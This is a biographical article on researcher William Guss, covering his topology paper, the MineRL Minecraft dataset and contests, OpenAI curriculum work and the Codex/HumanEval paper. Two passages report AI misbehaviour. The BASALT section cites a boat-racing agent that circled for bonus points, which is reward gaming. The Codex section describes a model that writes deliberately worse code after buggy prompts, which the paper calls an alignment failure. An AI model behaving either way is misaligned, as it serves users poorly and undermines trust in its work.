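# William Guss: a professional biography

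## Education at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon

William Guss is a machine-learning researcher who co-created MineRL, a dataset and contest series built on the video game Minecraft, as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Guss then did research at OpenAI, wrote a prompt-programming library called ell, and co-founded General Agents, a startup whose software operates a computer for the user. Guss most recently moved to Project Prometheus, the engineering-AI company that Jeff Bezos co-leads. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Prometheus appears to have bought General Agents in June 2025.

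### Berkeley

Most of the public information about Guss's student years comes from a short biography in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021), the proposal for the second MineRL contest, which includes a paragraph on each organiser. Organisers usually write these paragraphs themselves, so Guss's is best read as a self-description, though Amazon's pages support parts of it.

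Guss earned a bachelor's degree in pure mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, and held the Regents' and Chancellor's Scholarship, Berkeley's highest honour for incoming undergraduates. Guss co-founded the student organisation Machine Learning at Berkeley and received an Amazon Alexa Prize grant to develop conversational AI. Guss and colleagues connect Guss's childhood in a low-income neighbourhood of Salt Lake City, without basic access to computing, with a later commitment to equal access to AI.

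Guss led a Berkeley team in the Alexa Prize, a contest in which university teams built a "socialbot", a program that chats with people through Amazon's voice assistant. All Things Distributed's *Meet the Teams Competing for the Alexa Prize* (2016) listed the team, Machine Learning at Berkeley, among the sponsored entrants, each of which got $100,000, free cloud computing and Alexa devices. The team called itself Eigen and had four members. According to Amazon Science's *Eigen*, it was the only team in the contest made up entirely of undergraduates. John DeNero, who taught computer science at Berkeley, advised them.

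Amazon's profile lists two majors for Guss, one in pure mathematics and one in electrical engineering and computer science, while the later biography mentions only the mathematics degree. The profile also names a teammate, Phillip K., as a co-founder of Machine Learning at Berkeley. The students planned to train their socialbot by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), on the theory that good conversation depends on understanding what the other person wants. The University of Washington's team won the 2017 prize, according to Amazon Science.

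### The doctorate

Guss was in Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department by February 2018, when *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology* (Guss and Salakhutdinov, 2018) listed that affiliation. Guss's exact starting date there is unclear. The paper's co-author, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a deep-learning researcher who had joined the department two years earlier, became Guss's doctoral adviser. The proposal for the 2020 contest lists Guss as still a doctoral student under Salakhutdinov and, by then, also a research scientist at OpenAI.

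No public source seems to settle whether Guss completed the doctorate. The best evidence is indirect. *Ph.D. Dissertations, Carnegie Mellon University* (2026), a third party's copy of a list of machine-learning theses from 2005 to 2026, has no entry for Guss, though it includes two fellow students who helped organise MineRL, Nicholay Topin (2022) and Stephanie Milani (2025). It also lists theses whose text is unavailable, so a restricted thesis would probably still appear. However, the list is a copy, and its duplicate entries suggest that somebody maintains it by hand, so it may be incomplete. Guss's absence makes a completed doctorate less likely but doesn't rule it out.

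### A topological measure of network size

Guss's first research, begun before the doctorate, was theoretical. Amazon's profile already mentioned "theoretical neural network research", and in 2016 Guss wrote a solo paper, *Deep Function Machines*, on how assumptions about the shape of the input data affect the choice of network. The 2018 paper with Salakhutdinov addressed a practical version of that problem, how big a neural network has to be for a given dataset.

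A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Before training starts, someone has to choose the number of units in each layer (its width) and the number of layers (the network's depth). Existing theory described what networks of various sizes could express, but not how much expressive power a particular problem needed. Automated search could find a good design, but it was often unclear why the design was good. Guss and Salakhutdinov proposed measuring how complicated the data's shape is, then discarding every network too small to reproduce that shape.

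Suppose the data are points on a flat sheet, each labelled positive or negative. A trained network in effect colours in the region it classifies as positive. The aim is for this region to match the one where the positive points lie.

The paper compares such regions using Betti numbers, which come from algebraic topology, a branch of mathematics about properties of shapes that survive bending and stretching. Flat shapes have two Betti numbers. β₀ is the number of separate pieces, and β₁ is the number of holes.

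A shape made of a solid disc inside a ring, with a gap between them, has two pieces, so β₀ = 2. The ring goes around one hole and the disc has none, so β₁ = 1. Moving the disc out beside the ring changes neither number, because Betti numbers don't depend on where the pieces lie relative to each other.

| Shape | Pieces (β₀) | Holes (β₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Solid disc | 1 | 0 |
| Ring | 1 | 1 |
| Disc inside a ring | 2 | 1 |
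| Two discs | 2 | 0 |
| Two discs and two rings | 4 | 2 |

A network so small that it can colour only one solid blob cannot correctly classify the disc inside the ring. It can cover everything and wrongly include the gap, or cover the disc and miss the ring, and more training will not help. The paper's main theorem generalises this. If no network of a given design can produce a region with the right Betti numbers, then every network of that design misclassifies some points. This is because a network with no errors would colour exactly the true region, which has the right Betti numbers.

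The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because it doesn't set a minimum number of errors. A hairline slit through the ring turns it into a bent strip, which has no hole to count, yet a network that drew this strip instead of the ring would still get almost every point right. The converse also fails, because a region can have the right counts and be in the wrong place.

Real data are harder to analyze because they come as isolated points rather than shapes. Taken literally, a thousand points are a thousand pieces with no holes. Guss and Salakhutdinov handled this with a standard technique called persistent homology, which places a small ball around each point and grows all the balls at once. Pieces merge as the balls touch, and holes open up and later fill in. In one illustration, the number of pieces falls from 19 to 12 and then to 4, by which time a hole has appeared. Features that last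 through much of the growth probably belong to the underlying shape, while those that vanish quickly are probably noise.

The two built artificial two-dimensional datasets of 5,000 points each from discs and circles, ranging from a single piece with no holes to 30 pieces and 30 holes. They varied the depth of the networks from one to six layers and the width of the first layer from 1 to 500 units. Each later layer had as many units as the data had pieces. They trained each network design from 100 random starts, measuring the error during training and, at the end, the share of the data's pieces and holes that the network had reproduced. They capped that share at 100%, so extra holes did not lower a network's score.

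Guss and Salakhutdinov found that networks' ability to learn a dataset jumped at threshold sizes, and they called these jumps "topological phase transitions". A network with a single layer of 12 units could learn two discs perfectly, but no single-layer network with 12 units or fewer could reproduce two discs and two rings, whatever its starting weights. Single-layer networks had particular difficulty with holes. On data with two pieces and one hole, as in a disc inside a ring, three-layer networks failed to converge when the first layer had fewer than four units. More complicated data took longer to learn at the threshold width, and adding width beyond the threshold made learning faster.

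Depth appeared to lower the width a network needs. From the measurements the paper conjectures that the number of pieces a network can draw grows at least as fast as h^L, where h is the width of the first layer and L the number of layers. It then infers a minimum width:

h ≥ C × β₀^(1/L)

Here C is a constant that the paper does not specify. Without it, data in 16 pieces would need a width of 16 with one layer, 4 with two layers and 2 with four.

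That inference has a gap. If networks can draw *at least* about h^L pieces, a width of roughly β₀^(1/L) is enough. Showing that a network needs that much width would require a proof that it can draw *at most* about h^L pieces, and experiments can only suggest that limit. Training might also fail to find a solution that a small network could represent. The thresholds are therefore good evidence about what these networks learned under this training procedure, but weaker evidence about what they could represent.

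The paper also tests the idea on real datasets, using a formula fitted to the artificial ones to predict a minimum width for single-layer networks. The best error at the predicted width was close to zero in every case shown. The paper describes these findings as preliminary, and wrong predictions often resulted from the choice of how long a feature must last to count as real. As printed, the formula also gives little guidance for data without holes, because it predicts a minimum width of 2 however many pieces the data has.

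Images were harder still, because the algorithms coped badly with more than three dimensions. Guss and Salakhutdinov therefore compressed CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, to three dimensions before analysing 1,000 points from the "car" class. They found a large, lasting loop, which they attributed to the cars being photographed from many angles. The result shows that real data can have interesting topology, but not that an engineer can use that topology to choose the size of an image network. All the threshold experiments used two-dimensional inputs and fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Guss and Salakhutdinov left convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time, to future work. The paper is still cited, for example in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025).

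### Learning by trial and learning by example

Guss's other doctoral subject was reinforcement learning, which the Berkeley team had planned to use for its socialbot. He focused on reducing the amount of practice it needs. This work led to MineRL.

In reinforcement learning, a program (usually called an agent) acts in an environment such as a game. At each step it receives an observation, such as the current screen image, and picks an action. It occasionally receives a reward, a number that is higher for better outcomes. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to reward, so nobody has to specify how to do the task.

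Reinforcement learning takes an enormous amount of practice. An untrained agent acts mostly at random, and if the reward comes only after a long chain of correct steps, the agent may never reach it. *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019) lists how much play some well-known systems needed. Standard methods took between 200 and more than 900 hours to reach human level on simple Atari games. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, used 200 years of play, and OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, used over 11,000 years.

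Sample efficiency describes how little interaction with an environment a method needs to learn a task. A method that masters a game in ten hours is more sample-efficient than one that takes a thousand. This matters most outside games. A self-driving car, for example, can't learn by crashing repeatedly, and simulators are often too crude to replace real roads. In the 2020 proposal, Guss and colleagues also linked sample efficiency to equal access, arguing that as computing costs grow, fewer and fewer researchers can afford to reproduce the leading results, let alone improve on them.

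Starting from human demonstrations can reduce the practice an agent needs. A demonstration records what a person saw and did at each moment of a task. MineRL's recordings store a video frame and details such as the player's inventory, paired with the player's key presses and mouse movements, 20 times a second. Imitation learning trains a system to copy the person's behaviour by predicting what they did from what they saw.

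Imitation needs no reward and, in its simplest form, no interaction with the environment. A well-known weakness is that small mistakes add up. An agent that drifts slightly off course ends up in situations the person it is copying never encountered, where it has no example to follow. It also copies the person's bad habits. Researchers therefore often use demonstrations to give the agent a reasonable start, then improve it with reinforcement learning.

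In 2019 Guss and colleagues judged that even these combinations needed too much interaction for many complex real-world problems. They argued that part of the problem was a shortage of data, since reinforcement learning had plenty of simulators but no large, labelled collection of human demonstrations covering a broad range of tasks.

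## Creating MineRL and running its contests

Guss and a small team at Carnegie Mellon built MineRL to fill that gap. They also hoped it would open the field to groups without much computing power. In *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*, their proposal for the first MineRL contest, Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021) argued that open data could help. Computing power always costs money, but anyone can use a public dataset.

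### Recording the dataset

The 2019 paper on the dataset lists Guss and Brandon Houghton, then a research assistant at Carnegie Mellon, as equal contributors. Their co-authors were Nicholay Topin, Phillip Wang, Cayden Codel, Manuela Veloso and Ruslan Salakhutdinov.

Minecraft has no set goal and takes place in a large, randomly generated world of blocks. Players gather materials to make tools, which let them reach better materials. To collect demonstrations, Guss and colleagues ran a public Minecraft server. Players agreed to anonymous recording, installed a plugin, chose a task and earned in-game currency for doing it well.

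The plugin saved the data passing between the player's computer and the server, not a video of the screen, so the team could replay a session inside the game and render it again with different textures, lighting or camera positions. This allowed the contest organisers to produce new versions of the game, with matching recordings, that no entrant had seen.

The first release held over 60 million state-action pairs, one for each recorded moment of play. At 20 pairs per second, that is about 830 hours. The paper gives "500+ hours", which is compatible but oddly low, and doesn't explain the difference. The recordings came from 1,002 player sessions and covered six tasks, from chopping wood to open-ended survival.

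Guss and colleagues then tested whether the recordings helped agents learn two of the easier tasks. In wood-chopping, where the maximum score is 64, a standard reinforcement learning method scored 3.7, no better than random play, while plain imitation scored 43.9. In a navigation task that rewarded every step towards the goal, reinforcement learning scored 55.6 alone and 95.0 with demonstrations added, while plain imitation scored only 5.6. Demonstrations helped in both tasks, but no single way of using them worked well in both. Even the best agents scored far below the typical human player.

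### The 2019 contest

Guss was the lead organiser of the first contest, held at NeurIPS 2019, a major machine-learning conference. The proposal lists eleven other organisers as equal contributors. The main task was ObtainDiamond, in which an agent starts with nothing in a random place and has 15 minutes of play, or 18,000 steps, to mine a diamond. The agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel image and a list of what it is carrying.

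Random exploration has practically no chance of finding a diamond, because the agent must first make a series of tools. The organisers therefore rewarded each item along the way, once per game:

| Item | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
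| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

A contest score is an average over many games. An agent that always made an iron pickaxe but never found a diamond would score 547.

The organisers limited each agent to 8 million steps of practice, which is about 111 hours of play or fewer than 450 full-length games. The proposal also planned to limit training to four days on a single graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for training neural networks. The organisers allowed six days, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020).

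In the first round, teams submitted trained agents. The best 13 teams submitted only their training code in the second round. The organisers used that code to train new agents from scratch in a version of the game with new textures and altered actions. They also deleted any file over 4 megabytes to keep teams from submitting pretrained networks. The final ranking therefore measured how well each team's method learned.

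Over 1,000 people registered and teams made 662 submissions, but no agent found a diamond. Milani and colleagues describe the leading methods:

- **CDS (61.61)** split the task into stages and mixed human demonstrations with the agent's own experience, adjusting the proportions during training.
- **mc_rl (42.41)** also split the task into stages, but learned entirely from demonstrations, without any practice in the game.
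- **i4DS (40.80)** trained its agent to predict what people did, then improved it with reinforcement learning.

The winner's average score was a little below the total for an agent that makes a furnace and gets no further. In its best game, the winner got within a step or two of the diamond.

The ranking gives some support for using demonstrations. Seven of the top nine teams used them, while karolisram, which relied on reinforcement learning alone, came ninth with a score of 7.87. But the teams differed in many other ways, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of demonstrations.

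Microsoft also funded $500 computing grants for 50 people who lacked the hardware to enter, and each second-round team got $1,500 of computing credit. This fitted the organisers' aim of widening access, but richer teams still had an advantage because the training limit capped only the final run, not the number of experiments a team could do beforehand. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) noted in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* that extensive tuning took a lot of computing power because MineRL was slow, running at no more than 300 steps a second per copy of the game.

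### Disguising the game in 2020

Entrants in 2019 had put much of their effort into simplifying the controls by hand, using what they knew about Minecraft. This helped their scores, but researchers learned little from it about learning in general. So Guss, again the lead organiser, and the 2020 team hid what the controls meant.

Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, explain the method. They trained one network, g, to turn each action into a list of 64 numbers between −1 and 1, and another, f, to turn the list back into an action. An entrant's agent saw and produced only the numbers. The networks learned by minimising

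L = E[d(f(g(y)), y) + H(g(y), Z)] + E[H(f(z), X)]

Here y is a random real action, z is a random list of numbers, X is the set of legal actions and Z is the set of permitted lists. The function d measures the mismatch between an action and its decoded version, so every action stays recoverable. H is zero inside the permitted set and grows outside it, which keeps the codes in range and makes almost any list the agent picks decode to a legal action. The organisers disguised the inventory in the same way but left the screen image unchanged.

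They also added a track in which agents could learn only from demonstrations. The limits were 8 million steps and four days on one GPU, the most the organisers thought consumer hardware could match.

Many teams got around the disguise by grouping the coded actions in the human recordings into 100 or more clusters and letting the agent choose among them. This let the teams use the recordings to identify which of the endless possible codes were worth using. The new rules therefore made demonstrations more valuable than they would be in an ordinary game, where a programmer can read the list of controls.

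The organisers' sample agents offer a cleaner comparison of methods than the 2019 ranking because one group built them all under the contest's conditions. The two agents that learned from demonstrations scored 2.94 and 2.39, while the two that used standard reinforcement learning scored 0.42 and 0.11, meaning they usually failed to collect a single log.

No team found a diamond in 2020 either. Guss and colleagues reported a top score of 72.51, but Kanervisto and colleagues disclosed in a footnote that the organisers later disqualified the team with that score for breaking the rules. That left HelloWorld first with 39.55, well below the 2019 winner's score. The best agent trained only on demonstrations scored 13.29. The number of participants fell from 1,115 to 707, although the organisers had hoped for 1,300. They attributed a drop in submissions partly to the pandemic.

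### BASALT

In 2021 MineRL gained a second contest, BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), in which Guss had a smaller part. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who had done a doctorate at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, led it. Guss is sixth of 13 authors on the proposal (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021, in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*) and is not an author of the report on the results. BASALT still used MineRL's recording system and software.

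The contest set four tasks, each described in plain English:

- find a cave
- make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it
- build a pen in a village and lure a pair of animals inside
- build a house in the style of the village without damaging anything

A program can easily check whether an agent is holding a diamond, but it is much harder to write one that recognises a scenic view or a matching house, so these tasks had no reward function. A crude reward function can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Shah and colleagues cite an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle endlessly for bonus points instead of finishing the race.

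People therefore judged the results. A rater read the task description, watched videos of two agents attempting it and chose the better one. A rating system called TrueSkill turned thousands of these choices into a score for each agent on each task. To combine the tasks, the organisers converted each score x into

(x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

where μ is the average score on that task and σ is the spread of scores. The minimum of 1 stops tiny differences from counting for too much when all the agents perform alike. This happened with the house, which nobody built well.

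About 300 people registered for the 2021 BASALT competition, and ten teams entered all four tasks. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) ranks KAIROS first with a score of 0.67, obsidian second with 0.61 and NotYourRL third with 0.55. The organisers' simple imitation agent scored −0.21. The top three were so close that another round of judging might have reordered them. Even on cave-finding, the easiest task, the best agents succeeded much less often than people do.

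BASALT was meant to encourage many kinds of human feedback, but the winners relied mostly on demonstrations. KAIROS combined hand-written rules with a navigation system trained by imitation, and obsidian used imitation alone. NotYourRL trained a model to predict which of two clips was better. The model was right over 80% of the time but didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out. The team had generated the comparisons automatically for lack of time, so the result is weak evidence of how well real human judgements would have worked.

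Demonstrations could thus show an agent what to do when nobody could write down a reward, as well as saving practice time. The contest returned in 2022 with a focus on adapting large pretrained models, according to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023).

### Finding diamonds with and without demonstrations

In the 2019 proposal, Guss and colleagues wrote that early results suggested demonstrations would be "crucial in solving the main competition environment".

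The first diamonds in a MineRL contest came in 2021. Kanervisto and colleagues, who thank Guss as a fellow organiser, had concluded that the strict rules were limiting active participation to experts in reinforcement learning, although Guss's team had justified those rules partly as a way to widen access. The organisers kept the restricted track and added an easier one with no limits on training or hand-written code.

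WinOrGoHome won the easier track, finding a diamond in 21 of 100 games. It used reinforcement learning with 20 hand-picked actions and a more detailed set of rewards, and trained for 2.5 billion frames, over 300 times the restricted track's limit. The description of its method mentions no demonstrations, but the team still relied heavily on human knowledge to design the actions and rewards. Again, no entry in the restricted track found a diamond, and the best score there was 76.97.

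OpenAI took a different approach in 2022, using far more human play. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, started from the fact that the internet is full of Minecraft videos, but the videos don't show which keys the player pressed. Houghton was one of the authors. Guss was not, although they had worked on earlier Minecraft experiments at OpenAI. The method had four steps:

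1. Contractors played while software recorded their screens and controls. The researchers used 1,962 hours of this play to train a model that infers each action from the frames before and after it.
2. That model labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with its best guesses.
3. A second model learned to imitate the labelled videos, with extra training on the early stages of the game.
4. Reinforcement learning then improved this model, with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

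The finished agent found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games, compared with 15% for the human players tested. An agent trained with the same reinforcement learning but without the videos earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. This comparison is the strongest evidence for Guss's prediction, but the mouse and keyboard controls partly explain the second agent's failure. Collecting one log meant holding down the attack button for 60 steps in a row, and an agent that decided at random whether to attack at each step would do this about once in a billion billion attempts. MineRL's contests had simpler controls, with crafting reduced to a single action.

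OpenAI's project was also on a very different scale from the contests:

| | Human recordings | Practice in the game | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted contest track | About 830 hours | 8 million frames | None, 2019–2021 |
| WinOrGoHome, 2021 | None mentioned | 2.5 billion frames | 21% of 15-minute games |
| OpenAI's video-trained agent, 2022 | About 70,000 hours of video and 1,962 labelled hours | About 14 billion frames | Almost 20% of 10-minute games |

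Training OpenAI's largest imitation model took 720 GPUs about nine days, roughly 1,600 times the computing time allowed in the 2020 contest. The diamond agent used a model half that size, so it presumably took less computing. Very few university groups could have afforded this training, which was the problem Guss and colleagues had described in 2019. But OpenAI released the contractor recordings and the trained models, so other researchers could build on the work without paying for the recordings and training again.

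DreamerV3, developed mainly at DeepMind, then found diamonds without any human data. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), and *Nature* published a version in 2025. They trained a network to predict what would happen after each possible action. The agent practised largely inside these predictions, looking 16 steps ahead at a time, so it learned more from each hour of real play. It used the same settings as in over 150 other tasks, with no hand-designed sequence of lessons.

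This refutes the strong form of the prediction, that an agent can't find a diamond without demonstrations, but not the weaker claim that demonstrations reduce the practice an agent needs. Hafner and colleagues report the share of training runs that ever found a diamond, which isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rate per game.

The most recent major result, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), introduced Dreamer 4, which again learned from recordings and was the first agent to get diamonds from them alone, with no practice in the real game. Guss's team had set essentially the same challenge in the demonstrations-only track of the 2020 contest. Dreamer 4 learned a simulation of Minecraft from the recordings and practised inside the simulation. It used a hundredth of the data that OpenAI's agent did, but it was trained on between 256 and 1,024 of Google's specialised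 AI chips, whereas the contest had allowed one GPU.

By 2026, researchers had solved the problem of finding a diamond, both with and without recordings of human play. The diamond contests ended in 2021 without anyone solving it within the original limits of 8 million steps and a few days on one GPU, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so since.

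## Research at OpenAI

Guss ran the 2020 MineRL contest while working as a research scientist at OpenAI. The exact start date of the job is unclear. The contest proposal by Guss and colleagues appeared online in January 2021 but describes the contest as upcoming, so Guss had probably joined in 2020 or earlier. Two other organisers, Brandon Houghton and John Schulman, also gave OpenAI as their affiliation.

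It is even less clear when Guss left OpenAI. In June 2021, Guss and colleagues' report on the contest gave both an OpenAI and a Carnegie Mellon email address for Guss. A month later, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the proposal for that contest, still listed Guss as an OpenAI research scientist and a doctoral student. In December, *WebGPT* (2021), a paper about an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web, thanked Guss for "helpful discussions", which suggests contact with the company but not necessarily a job there.

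By November 2025, SiliconANGLE was describing OpenAI as Guss's former employer. He presumably left before co-founding General Agents, which Prometheus reportedly bought in June 2025. When and why he left do not appear to be public.

### Minecraft and real robots

Guss's published work at OpenAI covers two subjects, Minecraft and computer programming. In *Meet a Minecrafter*, an undated Microsoft Research video, Guss talks with Katja Hofmann, who led Project Malmo, Microsoft's platform for AI experiments in Minecraft. They discuss how they use the game in their research and how lava might one day help a house-cleaning robot know where the carpet is. Presumably, an agent would practise avoiding lava in the game, where mistakes do no damage, and a robot would later use the same skill to keep a wet mop off the carpet. Microsoft doesn't attribute the robot example to either speaker in its summary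 of the video.

In the 2020 proposal, Guss and colleagues argued that the contest was a step towards using the winning methods on real problems, because robots face many of the same difficulties as Minecraft agents. A Minecraft agent sees the world in first person, and its surroundings vary from place to place and change as it acts. The argument relies on this resemblance. The contests tested agents only in the game, where the physics is far simpler than what a robot faces.

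### Choosing what to practise next

*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga et al., 2021) built on MineRL's software but used no human demonstrations. Guss was one of its 12 authors, all at OpenAI. They argued that good demonstrations are hard to collect in many fields, and that an agent that only imitates people can't become much better than the best of them. They tried instead to make trial and error more efficient by choosing which tasks the agent practised.

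They called the task "Simon Says". The program named one of 107 items, such as dirt or a diamond, and the agent had five minutes to get it for a reward of 1. Then the program named another item, and play continued in the same world. (The list also contained six more items that the team later realised were impossible to get.)

Picking items at random wastes most of the practice, because an agent can't learn to make an iron pickaxe before it can mine stone. If each of 100 tasks depends on the one before, only one attempt in 100 goes to the task the agent is ready to learn.

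One common remedy is to have the agent practise tasks it completes some of the time, on the theory that these are neither too easy nor too hard. But a middling success rate can have other causes. For example, an agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens a fifth of the time, its success rate can't rise above 20%, and under this rule it would keep practising the task after mastering it.

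Kanitscheider and colleagues therefore looked for tasks on which the success rate was changing. For each task they kept two running averages of the success rate. One, p_fast, responds quickly to new results, and the other, p_slow, lags behind it. They defined learning progress as the gap between the two, after a formula f has adjusted each average:

LP = |f(p_fast) − f(p_slow)|

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

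The formula exaggerates changes at low success rates. Learning progress is about 0.19 when p_slow is 10% and p_fast is 20%, but only about 0.02 when they are 60% and 70%. The team wanted an agent that could get many items occasionally rather than a few items perfectly. The agent spent about 90% of its practice on roughly the fifth of tasks with the most learning progress.

The vertical bars mean that the gap counts in either direction, so the agent also practices tasks it is starting to forget. The team compared this two-way version with a one-way version that counted only improvement.

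They also gave the agent a small bonus for collecting items it hadn't been asked for, and halved the bonus each time it collected the same item again. This encouraged exploration but could also distract the agent, which might earn more by gathering easy items than by attempting a hard one. A second version of the bonus therefore covered only items that the agent got less than 10% of the time when asked.

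The team counted an item as learned once the agent got it in more than 5% of attempts:

| How the agent practised | Items learned, out of 107 |
|---|---|
| Random tasks, no bonus | 17 |
| Random tasks, fixed bonus | 43 |
| Random tasks, adjusting bonus | About 70 |
| One-way learning progress, adjusting bonus | 79 |
| Two-way learning progress, adjusting bonus | 82 |

Most of the improvement came from the bonuses. The curriculum, the rule for choosing tasks, added about 12 items to the 70 the agent learned without it. The team reported no run with the curriculum alone, so it is unclear how well it works without a bonus.

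The one-way version was also less stable than its score suggests. When the agent got better at finding saplings, for example, the program gave it more surface tasks. As it improved at those, it was given still more of them and forgot how to collect underground items. It later relearned the underground tasks, and the cycle began again. The two-way version avoided this by returning to those tasks as soon as the agent got worse at them.

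The best agent learned to get a few items that require diamonds, a year before OpenAI's video-trained agent and without recordings of people playing. It didn't solve the MineRL contest's problem, though. Each run took 32 GPUs for 21 days, about 170 times the computing time allowed in the 2020 contest. The agent could also craft items with a single command and had a 50% chance of keeping its items from one game to the next.

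The results are preliminary. The team plotted only one run per method, though they reported little variation between runs, and didn't compare their curriculum with other researchers' methods. They released the paper as "partial work" because other priorities kept them from finishing it to the usual standard.

The paper records who did what, which is unusual for Guss's OpenAI work. Guss, David Farhi, Houghton and Peter Zhokhov designed and tested the Simon Says task and the fixed bonus, which raised the number of items from 17 to 43. Ingmar Kanitscheider, Joost Huizinga and Jeff Clune conceived the project, and Kanitscheider designed and ran the experiments. All the authors helped prepare Minecraft for the research.

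### Codex and HumanEval

A month later, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI language model that writes computer programs. Codex learned from a much larger record of human work. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2020, could already write simple programs, although nobody had trained it specifically for this. The team wanted to know how much better a specialised model would be.

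In May 2020 the team collected Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website. They discarded files that were probably machine-generated, had very long lines, or contained little ordinary text, which left 159 gigabytes. They then trained GPT models further on this code. The largest had 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. To the team's surprise, starting from a model that had already learned English didn't improve the results, though it made training faster.

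Researchers had often graded generated code by how closely its text matched a reference answer. This is unreliable because two programs can look different but do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs from Codex often matched the reference answer better than correct ones did, so they ran each program and checked what it did.

Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems. Each gives the start of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. A solution counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's automatic tests, an average of 7.7 per problem. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already had solutions to many published ones.

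The problems vary widely in difficulty. The largest Codex model had a 90% chance of correctly adding 1 to every number in a list, but a 17% chance of correctly adding up the odd numbers in a list's even positions.

The main measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. The simplest way to measure it is to generate k attempts and see whether any of them works, but the result depends heavily on luck. The team instead generated a larger number of attempts, n, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated

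pass@k = average over all problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only wrong answers, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one right answer.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem and two are correct. Of the 10 possible pairs of attempts, three contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 for this problem is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. Calculating it from the 40% success rate instead, as 1 − 0.6², gives 64%. Chen and colleagues showed that this second method gives results that are too low on average. In the real test, they used 200 attempts per problem and values of k up to 100.

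With one attempt per problem, GPT-3 solved none and Codex solved 28.8%. GPT-J, a freely available model whose training data included some code, solved 11.4%. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7%.

Repeated attempts helped a great deal. With 100 tries at each problem, Codex solved 70.2% of them and Codex-S solved 77.5%. But these figures assume that tests are available to pick out a correct program. When the team instead chose the attempt to which Codex-S assigned the highest average probability, Codex-S solved 44.5%.

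The problems were also short, and Codex did poorly on longer instructions. Chen and colleagues built artificial tasks by chaining simple steps, such as converting text to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each added step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can program two such steps can usually program ten.

Codex also needed far more examples than a person does, the kind of inefficiency that Guss's doctoral work had tried to reduce. It trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, yet the team expected a strong student to solve more of the problems than Codex could after one introductory course.

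These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because later models solve more than 90% of HumanEval's problems.

### Flawed code in the prompt

Imitation learning in Minecraft can teach an agent a player's bad habits, and Codex had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues found that it wrote worse code when its prompt contained code with subtle bugs. The effect grew with model size, and telling Codex to write correct code didn't remove it.

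The likely reason is that Codex was trained to predict what comes next in a file, not to be useful to a programmer. In real projects, careless code tends to appear with more careless code, so a bug in the prompt makes further bugs a better prediction.

Chen and colleagues called this an alignment failure and distinguished it from incompetence, where a model can't write a correct program. A model is misaligned if it can write a correct program, and does so when the prompt is clean, but writes a worse one than the user wants when the prompt is flawed. They expected the problem to get worse with more data, larger models and longer training.

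The experiment is good evidence that Codex could do better than it did, because the same model performed better on clean prompts. The trend with model size is harder to interpret. A small model that fails nearly every problem can't do much worse, so the performance gap should widen somewhat as models improve. The trend also came from a single family of models, and it can't show whether different training would remove the effect.

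### Guss's part in Codex and Copilot

GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, brought this research to the public. Chen and colleagues state that "a distinct production version" of Codex powered it, so they tested different models from the one Copilot's users had. They also thank GitHub for its partnership in building the tool.

Guss is 33rd of the paper's 58 authors and isn't among the six marked as equal contributors. Unlike the Minecraft paper, it doesn't list who did what, so Guss may have worked on the training data, the models, the tests or something else. It is fair to credit Guss with contributing to the research behind Copilot. Guss may also have helped to build Copilot itself, but the paper alone can't confirm that.

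## The ell library, General Agents and Prometheus

The Codex team had found that flaws in a prompt could make a model write worse code. Guss later wrote ell, a free Python library to help programmers manage their prompts. He created its project page on GitHub in July 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *MadcowD/ell* ("MadcowD" is his GitHub username).

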